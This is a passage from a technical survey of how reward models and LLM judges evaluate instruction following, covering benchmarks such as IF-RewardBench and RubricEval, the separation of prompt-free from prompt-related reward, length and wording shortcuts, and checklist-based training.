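| OffsetBias reward model | 93.0 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 74.0 |

Nemotron matched GPT-4o on the pairs built to mislead but scored 12 points lower on InstruSum. InstruSum's instructions average 1,150 words because they include the article to be summarized, and the two summaries in each pair differ in how well they meet one request. The weakness that IF-RewardBench found in 2026 was therefore already visible in 2024, when these were among the best reward models.

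### Ranking with a checklist

In the other half of IF-RewardBench, a judge receives the checklist and marks each constraint as met or broken. A response's score is then the share of its n constraints that the judge marked as met:

r(y) = (1/n) Σ jₖ

Scalar reward models can't be tested this way, because they don't output judgements on individual constraints. Wen and colleagues included a human baseline, in which new annotators followed the original labelling procedure.

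The table also gives F1 scores. For broken constraints, F1 combines the share of the judge's "broken" verdicts that were right with the share of broken constraints that the judge found.

| Evaluator | F1, met constraints | F1, broken constraints | Kendall, with checklist | Kendall, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | not tested |
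| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |

The human score of 0.755 and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609 come from the task with a checklist, while the reward models' scores come from the task without one. These scores aren't directly comparable, because every judge in the table that was tested both ways scored higher with a checklist. Nobody measured how well people rank these responses without a checklist, so the fairest comparison for the Skywork model's 0.133 is Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513.

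The judges have the most trouble finding violations. The responses meet 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "met" would get an F1 of about 0.85 on met constraints and zero on broken ones. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct scores close to that. Its errors matter because rankings depend entirely on which response broke a constraint, and if a judge marks every constraint as met, all the responses tie.

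Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. Compared with people, they did worst on style and situation constraints, the latter being requests to play a role or write from within a given scenario. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no label may be too coarse for these, since a response can partly match a requested style, such as Churchill's.

Judges were less accurate on instructions that set a sequence or a condition than on plain lists of requirements. An example of a sequence is an introduction to the Mona Lisa that must give the year of creation first, then the background, and finally the painting's impact. An example of a condition is to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. Accuracy also fell as instructions gained more constraints and when conversations reached four or more turns.

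Responses from stronger chatbots were harder to judge than those from weaker ones, probably because they contain fewer mistakes and differ less from each other. A test that uses responses from a weak chatbot may therefore overstate how useful an evaluator will be for training a strong one.

More computation helped up to a point. With the checklist, GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when the researchers turned off its long reasoning. A majority vote over seven separate judgments raised the score to 0.484, and using nine judgments did not raise it further.

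### Judging one item at a time

Wen and colleagues had judges mark the whole checklist at once. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges do better with one item at a time. Its benchmark has 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a response and a single checklist item.

People wrote or checked the items, but language models supplied most of the labels, in three steps:

1. Four judge models marked each full checklist. The researchers dropped every item on which all four agreed.
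2. The same four judged the remaining items separately and gave reasons. Items on which they now agreed became the Easy set, with 2,034 cases.
3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments about the rest. Items on which these two agreed became the Hard set, with 1,452 cases.

Two people checked a sample of 160 cases and agreed with 85.0% of the labels, so label errors may limit even a perfect judge to a score of about 85%.

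Pan and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on items that a response met and its accuracy on items that the response broke, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o, which many chatbot benchmarks use as their judge, scored 84.4% on the Easy set and 56.0% on the Hard set. On the Hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped produce the labels.

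The next table shows balanced accuracy in percent on a mixture of Easy and Hard items, for each way of asking.

| How the judge works | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole checklist, with reasons | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One item at a time, verdicts only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One item at a time, with reasons | 77.4 | 82.2 |

The advantage of judging items separately is probably smaller than it looks, because the selection of items favours it. The benchmark contains only items on which judges disagreed when they saw the whole list, and the Easy set contains those on which they agreed once they saw each item alone. But the pattern also held on the Hard set, where judges still disagreed after seeing each item alone.

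Giving reasons helped here but not in *ReIFE*, perhaps because the judges were asked different questions. When a judge is asked which response is better overall, its explanation can focus on qualities the user never asked for, as Zeng and colleagues noticed with GPT-4. This is less likely when the question is about a single requirement.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, including which response completes the user's request. Model judges often gave reasons that supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts, and asking for reasons didn't consistently improve agreement with people. Ten of the 12 judges also chose the longer response more often than people did.

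### Newer judges

Two later tests used human labels throughout and covered newer models. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or broken. In one example, the user wants two sentences without the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." A judge has to notice that this breaks the rule even though the sentences are otherwise fine.

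Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but a judge that always answered "met" would score 85.0%, because 555 of the 653 constraints were met. GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on scored below that baseline, at 80.9%. The average of the F1 scores for the three labels is a fairer measure, and always answering "met" would score about 0.31 on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 0.637, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.616. When a constraint was only partly met, judges marked it as met more often than as partly met.

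Lee and colleagues also repeated each judgment five times with some randomness in the model's output. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave different answers on 14.7% of the constraints, compared with 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If developers used these judgments as a reward, two identical responses could receive different scores.

The best judges came close to people on clear-cut items. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 items about long research reports and records of AI agents working on code. They removed items that depended on taste or lacked the evidence to settle them. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

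| Evaluator | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

Most judges did worse on the coding records than on the reports, possibly because the coding records are about seven times as long, averaging 49,400 tokens. One item required an assistant not to quote its system prompt. The assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge marked the item as met, apparently because the refusal itself was correct.

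These results are consistent with the low scores on RubricEval's Hard set, which contains only items on which good judges disagreed. The set used here contains items that people could settle from the evidence, and real checklists contain both kinds.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *ComplexIF* (2026) had three judges grade the same responses from 14 chatbots. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a pass on 68.1% of the tasks, GPT-OSS 120B on 64.3% and GPT-5.5 on 61.2%. The 7-point gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge is several times the difference between the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, two of the chatbots tested. A consistently strict judge can still rank responses correctly, but scores from different judges aren't comparable.

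### Choosing among fresh responses

Wen and colleagues also tested whether evaluators that score well on their benchmark choose good responses in use. They took 300 new instructions from a chat platform and had one of the 16 chatbots write eight responses to each. People labelled whether each response met each constraint, and 15 evaluators each picked the response they judged best. The last column of the table gives the average share of constraints met by the responses each evaluator chose without a checklist.

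| Evaluator | LLMBar Adversarial | RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | IF-RewardBench | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 71.3% | 0.456 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 0.513 | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 0.288 | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 64.4% | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.5% | 38.8% | 0.124 | 80.4% |
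| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.9% | 33.1% | 0.000 | 79.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked responses no better than chance on IF-RewardBench, so its 79.6% is probably close to what random choice would give. Gemini 3 Flash's result was about 6 points higher, and the Skywork model's was about 2 points higher. With 300 instructions, a 2-point difference could be partly luck.

The Skywork model and Gemini 3 Flash score less than a point apart on LLMBar's Adversarial set, so that test no longer separates them. LLMBar is closer to saturation than RewardBench 2, though Wen and colleagues describe both as approaching it. On RewardBench 2's precise instruction following items, the best evaluator still missed a fifth, and the Skywork model missed more than a third.

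IF-RewardBench reports that it predicts best-of-8 results better than the older tests do, and the published scores support this. Across the 15 evaluators, the Kendall correlation with the best-of-8 results is about 0.83 for IF-RewardBench, 0.63 for LLMBar's Adversarial set, 0.61 for precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, and 0.58 for the IFBench pairs. But the best-of-8 test used new instructions with the same 16 chatbots, labelling procedure and definition of quality as IF-RewardBench, so the result is closer to a repeat of the test than to independent evidence that it predicts what users will notice.

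The checklist helped less here than in the rankings. Eight of the 12 judge models, including the four strongest, chose better responses without it. GPT-5 mini's choices met 83.8% of the constraints with the checklist and 85.7% without. Ties are a likely cause. When a judge gives several responses full marks, their checklist scores are equal, and Wen and colleagues averaged the quality of the tied responses. Comparing the responses directly usually produces a single winner.

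## Why preference training does not force a model to use the instruction

A reward model can rank three quarters of ordinary comparisons correctly and still do little better than chance when similar instructions call for different responses. Mao and colleagues trace this weakness to the training objective. Their argument has three steps:

1. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and the rejected response widens, whatever causes the gap.
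2. There are so many possible responses that nearly every pair in a dataset appears under only one instruction.
3. The training data therefore almost never penalize a model for ranking a pair the same way under every other instruction.

So a model that looks only at the responses could fit the data.

### A scorer that never reads the instruction

Suppose the training data contain two comparisons. One instruction asks for "good morning" in French, and the annotator chose "Bonjour" over the misspelled "Bonjuor". The other asks for it in Spanish, and the annotator chose "Buenos días" over "Buenos daís". A scorer that checks only spelling gives "Bonjour" 2, "Buenos días" 3 and both misspellings 0, whatever the user asked. The losses are

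French pair: −log σ(2 − 0) = 0.127

Spanish pair: −log σ(3 − 0) = 0.049

Both are low, and the scorer ranks both pairs correctly. But if the user wants French and the candidates are "Bonjour" and "Buenos días", the scorer assigns a probability of σ(3 − 2) = 0.73 to the Spanish answer being preferred.

More training on the same data can make this worse. If every score triples, the losses fall to 0.0025 and 0.0001, while the probability of the wrong choice rises to 0.95.

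Different data would solve the problem. Suppose the dataset also compared the two correctly spelled answers under each instruction, with "Bonjour" chosen for French and "Buenos días" for Spanish. If a scorer that ignores the instruction puts a gap of d between them, its average loss on these two comparisons is

½ [ log(1 + eᵈ) + log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) ]

Suppose the training data contain the same two responses under two different instructions, and the preferred response changes with the instruction. A scorer that ignores the instruction gives the same score difference, d, in both cases. Its average loss is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.693, the loss from guessing. Only a scorer that uses the instruction can do better. Contrast Instructions contains such pairs, as do the reversed preferences that Pitis and colleagues used for training, but ordinary preference data rarely do.

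A model trained on ordinary data may still use the instruction, because it starts out as a language model that can already relate a question to its answer. In addition, a scorer that ignores the instruction does well on new comparisons only if good responses share features that are visible in the response alone, such as correct spelling here.

### Replacing the instruction in a trained model

Mao and colleagues tested how much the preferences of QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, depend on the instruction. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and measured the gap between the two responses' scores under the real instruction. When they replaced the instruction with others drawn at random from the same dataset, the gaps stayed centred around their original values.

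This means that much of the model's preference between two responses doesn't depend on what the user asked. It is less clear how harmful that is, because under a random instruction both responses are usually irrelevant and there may be no right answer about which is better. If only one contains an arithmetic mistake, a careful person might still prefer the other. The test also doesn't compare a response that suits the new instruction with one that doesn't, which is the choice the spelling scorer gets wrong.

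Other results suggest that models of this kind do use the instruction to judge whether a response is on topic. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from the same series, nearly always picked the on-topic response in RewardBench 2. A model can have a strong general preference between two responses to the same request and still detect when a response answers a different request.

### Separating the two parts of a reward

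Mao and colleagues write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₂ is the prompt-free reward, which stays the same under any instruction, and r₁ is the prompt-related reward, which changes with the instruction. Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap between two responses as the model's preference when the instruction is unknown. The prompt-related gap is what the instruction adds to that preference.

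The spelling scorer gives "Buenos días" 1 point more than "Bonjour" under both the Spanish and French instructions, so the whole gap is prompt-free. A good scorer might give "Buenos días" 1 point more under the Spanish instruction and 1 point less under the French one. If the two instructions are equally likely, that scorer's prompt-free gap is 0.

The sum alone doesn't determine the two parts, because we can add any function of the response to r₂ and subtract it from r₁. Mao and colleagues show that the obvious rule, setting r₂(y) to the average score of y over many instructions, can fail. In their example, response A scores 1,000,000 and response B scores 0 for 0.1% of instructions. For the other 99.9%, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The averages are 1,000 for A and 0.999 for B, so A gets a much higher r₂ even though the model prefers B for almost every instruction.

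A few very large gaps dominate the average. Averaging the two responses' scores over different sets of instructions is also a problem, because the loss doesn't determine how scores under different instructions compare.

Averaging preference probabilities avoids both problems, because each probability is at most 1 and depends only on the gap under one instruction. In the example, the average probability of preferring A is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.27 = 0.27, so the average favors B.

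### The mutual-information conditions

To turn this into a definition, the researchers treat each preference as a random label that is 1 if the model picks the first response and 0 if it picks the second. They use four labels:

- W comes from the full reward model, which sees the instruction.
- W̃ uses the model's average probability over instructions, so it is the preference with the instruction hidden.
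- Z comes from the prompt-related gap alone.
- Z̃ comes from the prompt-free gap alone.

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one random quantity tells us about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The two parts of the reward have to satisfy

I(Z ; W̃) = 0 and I(Z̃ ; W̃) = I(Z̃ ; W)

The left equation means that the prompt-related label carries no information about the model's preference when the instruction is hidden. The right equation means that the prompt-free label carries no more information about the model's preference when the instruction is visible than when it is hidden.

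A useless solution also satisfies both equations. If the prompt-related gap is always infinitely positive and the prompt-free gap infinitely negative, Z is always 1 and Z̃ is always 0, so neither label carries any information. The researchers exclude this case by choosing the solution in which Z has the highest entropy, or is least predictable.

They prove that an optimal solution makes the prompt-related part favour neither response on average. The prompt-free gap for a pair, Δr₂, is then the number that solves

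average over x of σ( Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂) ) = ½

where Δr is the full gap under instruction x. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a computer can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another model. If a pair has gaps of 3 and −1 under two equally likely instructions, the prompt-free gap is 1 and the prompt-related gaps are 2 and −2. In the example with the score of 1,000,000, the prompt-free gap is about −1, which correctly favours B.

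The result depends on which instructions go into the average. In theory, each instruction should count in proportion to how likely it is to have produced both responses. This would give almost all the weight to the real instruction, because an unrelated one would hardly ever produce the same long text, and nearly the entire gap would then count as prompt-free. For datasets where these probabilities aren't available, Mao and colleagues give the real instruction a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled instructions. The measured prompt-free gap therefore depends on p as well as on the reward model.

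The sum is also an approximation, since a real reward model might multiply the two parts or combine them in a more complicated way. The researchers acknowledge this, so they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a score. They use the prompt-free gap only to choose training examples.

### Choosing which comparisons to train on

At each training step, Mao and colleagues calculate the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses for each comparison in a batch. They train on the comparisons where the gap is small or negative and return the others to the dataset. They set the cut-off by splitting recent gaps into a low and a high cluster, and it moves as the model changes.

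A negative gap means the model's general preferences favour the rejected response. To correct such a comparison, training has to make the model use the instruction more or weaken those preferences. If the gap is large and positive, the model may already get the comparison right for reasons unrelated to the instruction, and further training could strengthen that shortcut.

They trained reward models on 300,000 of the 700,000 comparisons in a mixture that Liu and colleagues had found to give poor Chat Hard results. *RRM* (2025), the main competing method, adds mismatched instructions and responses to the training data, including pairs labelled as ties. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original RewardBench, averaged over three runs.

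| Starting model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 93 | 50 | 67 | 78 | 72 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RRM | 95 | 56 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Small prompt-free gaps first | 96 | 59 | 81 | 89 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 90 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | RRM | 94 | 52 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
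| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Small prompt-free gaps first | 94 | 56 | 69 | 81 | 75 |

The gains are larger than the variation between runs and carry over to choosing responses. With the Llama reward model trained on another public dataset, SHP, picking the best of 32 responses raised the length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 44.7%.

But the score on Chat Hard, the category closest to instruction following, was only 59%. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% there with the ordinary loss and better-chosen comparisons. The loss may let a model ignore the instruction, but the data seem to matter more for whether it does.

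Another experiment tested training on the same responses under instructions that reverse the preference. The researchers took comparisons from SHP and added a copy of each with the labels swapped. The copy's instruction also asked for a response "as short as possible" if the originally chosen response was the longer one, and as long as possible otherwise. A 1-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original comparisons alone. Training on the mixture with the new method gave 51.6%.

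According to Mao and colleagues, the ordinary model learned a strong prompt-free preference for the originally rejected responses because the length requests were easier to learn than the original preferences. So adding reversed comparisons doesn't guarantee that a small model will learn to use the instruction well. Their method recovered the score by concentrating on the original comparisons. This isn't clearly a success for instruction following, because a request for a short answer is also an instruction, and RewardBench doesn't show whether the model learned to follow it.

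Some responses are better under nearly any instruction, which raises a question about the researchers' goal of making prompt-free gaps small. Coherent text, for example, is usually better than gibberish. An ideal reward model would keep that preference but let the instruction override it, such as when a user asks for gibberish to test a spelling checker.

### Length

Length was one of the first shortcuts that researchers studied closely. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) investigated it, and later work cites the paper as evidence that reward models can easily reward length instead of quality.

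Mao and colleagues tracked how the preference develops during training on a dataset they built from SHP, in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of comparisons. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for those comparisons and fell for the other 20%, as expected if the model had learned to prefer length. The prompt-related gap grew more slowly. Their method raised the RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. On Chat Hard, where the wrong response tends to look better, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, so both models did much worse than chance.

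In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested length and relevance separately. They had a language model lengthen good responses without changing their content, then shorten the results. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the shortened version only 24.6% of the time. They also made longer versions that drifted slightly off topic. The reward model preferred the long versions that stayed on topic to these 50.0% of the time, the same as chance.

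The second comparison is more worrying for instruction following. Both responses are long and polite, so length can't explain much of the failure. The sample is about 100 responses, though, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Slight drift is also harder to spot than the completely different topics in many relevance tests.

### Particular words

Another shortcut affects chatbots trained with DPO when developers use them as evaluators. These chatbots are called implicit reward models because their score, β log(π / π₀), is computed from the probability of the response rather than by a separate scoring layer. A scalar reward model that has such a layer is called explicit.

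In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types on questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses all expressed agreement, and the rejected ones all expressed disagreement. The researchers then tested the models on paraphrases. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four small language models.

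| Responses | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new questions | 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrased, new questions | 100 | 1.9 |

An accuracy of 1.9% means the implicit models almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreement. They had learned which words to favour, and the preference reversed when the words changed.

During training, an implicit model raises the score of a response by making its exact tokens more likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Certainly" less likely in the same position. Razin and colleagues show that one training step can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words.

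For an explicit model, they calculate how a training step on (x, y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of a new response y′ to an instruction x′. If only the scoring layer is learning, the change is proportional to

h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) )

where h is the list of numbers that represents an instruction and response inside the language model, and the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. The score rises if the new representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Since these representations capture meaning, the preference can carry over to a paraphrase.

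The same formula suggests how a preference that ignores the prompt could spread across instructions. If h changes little when the instruction changes, a training step that raises the score of "Bonjour" for the French request will also raise it for the Spanish request. Similar values of h across prompts can also help the model generalize correctly when the same instruction is worded differently.

In the agreement experiment, the right answer is to agree with every statement, so an explicit model could get 100% without reading any of them. The experiment is good evidence about sensitivity to wording, but not about whether a model uses the instruction.

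Razin and colleagues found the same weakness in more realistic data. They trained six pairs of models on UltraFeedback and tested them on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The explicit models were usually more accurate, but the implicit models did about as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject as well as wording. On a puzzle about finding routes through a network, implicit models recognised 99.3% of the correct answers in new pairs but could not produce any. The researchers therefore reject the idea that implicit models do badly because they have to generate good answers as well as recognise them.

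### Causal remedies

Several methods try to remove the shortcuts by treating them as a causal problem. They distinguish features that should determine the reward, such as whether a response does what the user asked, from features that only correlate with good responses in the training data.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents a method called CROME. According to Lu and colleagues, CROME generates training examples by changing the attributes of a response that should affect its reward, so that those attributes influence the model more. How much this encourages the model to use the instruction depends on the attribute. A model that ignores the instruction could learn to penalize an arithmetic mistake, but leaving out the price is a flaw only if the user asked for it.

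Other methods change what the model can learn from. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that holds features such as length and flattery, and passes only the first part to the scoring layer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) targets biases more complex than a simple correlation with length. Removing such biases should help but may not be enough, since the spelling scorer has no preference for length or flattery and still picks the Spanish answer.

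Lu and colleagues try to measure the connection to the instruction directly. Their method, CARP, predicts the instruction from the response, much as FLIP does, but it compares lists of numbers instead of words. It has four steps:

1. Collect 20,000 instructions with four responses each, three of them from different language models.
2. Convert each response into a list of features, using a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once).
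3. Train a simple decoder to predict a numerical representation of the instruction from those features.
4. Measure the squared distance between the prediction and the real representation. A smaller distance means that the response fits the instruction better.

Using several responses to each instruction should help the decoder concentrate on what they share, which is mostly the subject of the request, and disregard differences in style. CARP then adds the distance s to the Bradley-Terry loss:

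loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ) )

where k sets its influence. Suppose the reward gap is 1 and the chosen response fits the instruction better, which makes the added term −0.5. The loss then treats the gap as 0.5, and the training step is about 40% larger than it would have been. If the chosen response fits worse, the step is smaller.

Lu and colleagues trained on 70,000 comparisons and measured accuracy on RewardBench. The last column of the table counts every pair equally, and all figures are percentages.

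| Starting model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
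| Gemma-2-2B | CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |

The larger model improved from 83.22% to 86.83%, or about 108 more correct pairs out of 2,985. It gained about 100 pairs in Reasoning and 25 in Chat Hard, but lost some in Chat and Safety. Most of the gain is therefore in mathematics and code, and in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the format of the answer shows which is correct. CARP did better on the test of rewritten responses, where it preferred the shorter version 48.0% of the time and the on-topic version 64.2% of the time.

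It isn't clear that these gains come from measuring how well responses follow the instruction. The decoder's distance separated good responses from longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it picked the chosen response over the rejected one in only 48.7% of 300 ordinary pairs, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength because the distance provides information that the human labels don't. Alternatively, the distance may measure only whether a response is on topic. If both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, that measure can't show which one does what the user asked.

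The improvement is still partly unexplained. The analysis assumes that chosen responses usually fit the instruction better than rejected ones, but the difference was slight across the 70,000 training pairs. The extra term may work by discouraging padding and flattery, or simply by keeping the model from fitting the training labels too closely. Training with the distances shuffled among comparisons would help distinguish these explanations.

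Safety is harder for this approach because a refusal of a dangerous request can look off topic, while a harmful answer fits the instruction well. CARP switches off the extra term when the chosen response fits the instruction much worse than the rejected one. This affected about 7% of the training pairs, but CARP still scored below ordinary training on Safety.

### Reading the instruction and missing a constraint

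Mao and colleagues' argument explains well why a reward model might choose an answer to the wrong question. It explains less about why a model recognises the right topic but overlooks a constraint, a failure that was common in RewardBench 2.

The prompt-related reward combines these two abilities. Suppose we split a reward further:

r(x, y) = g(y) + m(x, y) + Σ cₖ(x, y)

where g is the prompt-free part, m is credit for being on topic, and each cₖ is credit for meeting one constraint. When both responses are on topic, m is about the same for each and cancels. If avoiding the letter "e" is worth 0.2 and the response that breaks the rule gains 0.5 from its polish, the wrong response wins by 0.3. Making the model more sensitive to topic would not change that.

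Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to increase the 0.2. Suppose that 2% of comparisons depend on a single constraint and the model has a loss of 0.1 on the rest. If it ignores the constraint and gives both responses in those comparisons equal scores, its average loss is 0.112. Learning to check the constraint could reduce that only to about 0.1, and the skill may be difficult to learn. Mislabelled comparisons would make the improvement even smaller.

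The model may not detect the violation, as often happened when GPT-4o mini judged responses without writing code to check them. Changing the loss can't give the model an ability it lacks. The argument also doesn't explain why some evaluators prioritize a user's request over the system prompt.

Reward models probably have to be taught separately to favor on-topic responses and to judge whether a response follows precise instructions, since the change in training data that helped Malik and colleagues' models with the first skill barely improved the second. Comparisons between responses on different topics can teach a reward model to use the instruction. To teach it to check a word limit, developers probably need comparisons in which both responses are on topic and equally well written, but only one is within the limit.

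## What happens to language models trained on these rewards

Developers can make training comparisons depend on the user's requirements by grading two responses against a checklist. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduces this method, called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), and compares it with using labels from reward models. The researchers trained several copies of the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on responses to WildChat instructions, so the copies differed mainly in where their labels came from.

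### From flawed responses to a checklist

The researchers started with 130,000 instructions. For each one, four small Qwen2.5 models wrote responses of varying quality. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the responses and listed the ways a response could fail. It wrote each one as a yes/no question and gave it an importance weight from 0 to 100.

A simpler method has the large model turn the instruction directly into questions, but those questions more often combined several requirements. When the researchers compared both kinds of checklist by hand for 50 instructions, they preferred the one made from flawed responses in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. The checklists made from flawed responses also produced a slightly better chatbot on two of three tests, with no real difference on the third.

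They made the training pairs in five steps:

1. The policy writes two responses to an instruction.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model grades each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average counts.
3. If code can settle the question exactly, the model also writes a program. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the question's score is the average of the program's result and the judge's grade.
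4. The response's total is the weighted average Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where sₖ is its score on question k and wₖ is the weight.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and label the response with the higher total "chosen".

Suppose a user wants a playful product description of under 50 words. The word limit has a weight of 100 and the tone a weight of 60. The judge gives two responses 80 each for length, but the program passes only the first, so their length scores become 90 and 40. If the first scores 40 for tone and the second 95, the weighted totals are 71 and 61. The response within the limit wins, although the other would have won on the judge's scores alone.

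In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response. The researchers therefore added a question to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It asks whether the response directly addresses the request without off-topic material and suits the context.

### Skywork against checklists

The table shows percentages before and after training. The "plain judge" is the same 72-billion-parameter model giving 25 overall grades without a checklist.

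| Source of labels | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting chatbot) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 68.0 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Plain judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
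| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first four columns measure how well the chatbot meets stated requirements. Training on Skywork's labels lowered the strict IFEval score by 4.5 points, or about 24 of the 541 instructions, while training on checklists raised it by one instruction. Skywork's labels slightly raised the loose score, which also counts responses that pass after minor clean-up. Many of the Skywork-trained chatbot's new failures therefore came from small details that the clean-up removes. Those details would still matter to a user whose software has to read the output.

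FollowBench has five levels, each adding a constraint. The Skywork-trained chatbot lost most at the easiest level, where its score fell from 87.4% to 79.6%, and it did slightly better than the starting chatbot at the two hardest. Training on checklists helped most at the hardest level, raising the score from 54.4% to 61.8%. The two trained chatbots differed most on content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation in an answer about interest rates. The starting chatbot met all the constraints on 60.0% of these tasks, the Skywork-trained one on 52.8% and the checklist-trained one on 66.4%.

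Skywork's labels were better for general chat. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have a language model compare the chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. Skywork's labels raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points, while checklists raised it by 2.7. When AlpacaEval adjusts for length, Skywork's gain falls to 5.3 points, so longer answers explain about half of it. Skywork's labels also raised scores on InFoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements, so they don't damage instruction following in general. A developer who mainly wants to win side-by-side comparisons could choose Skywork.

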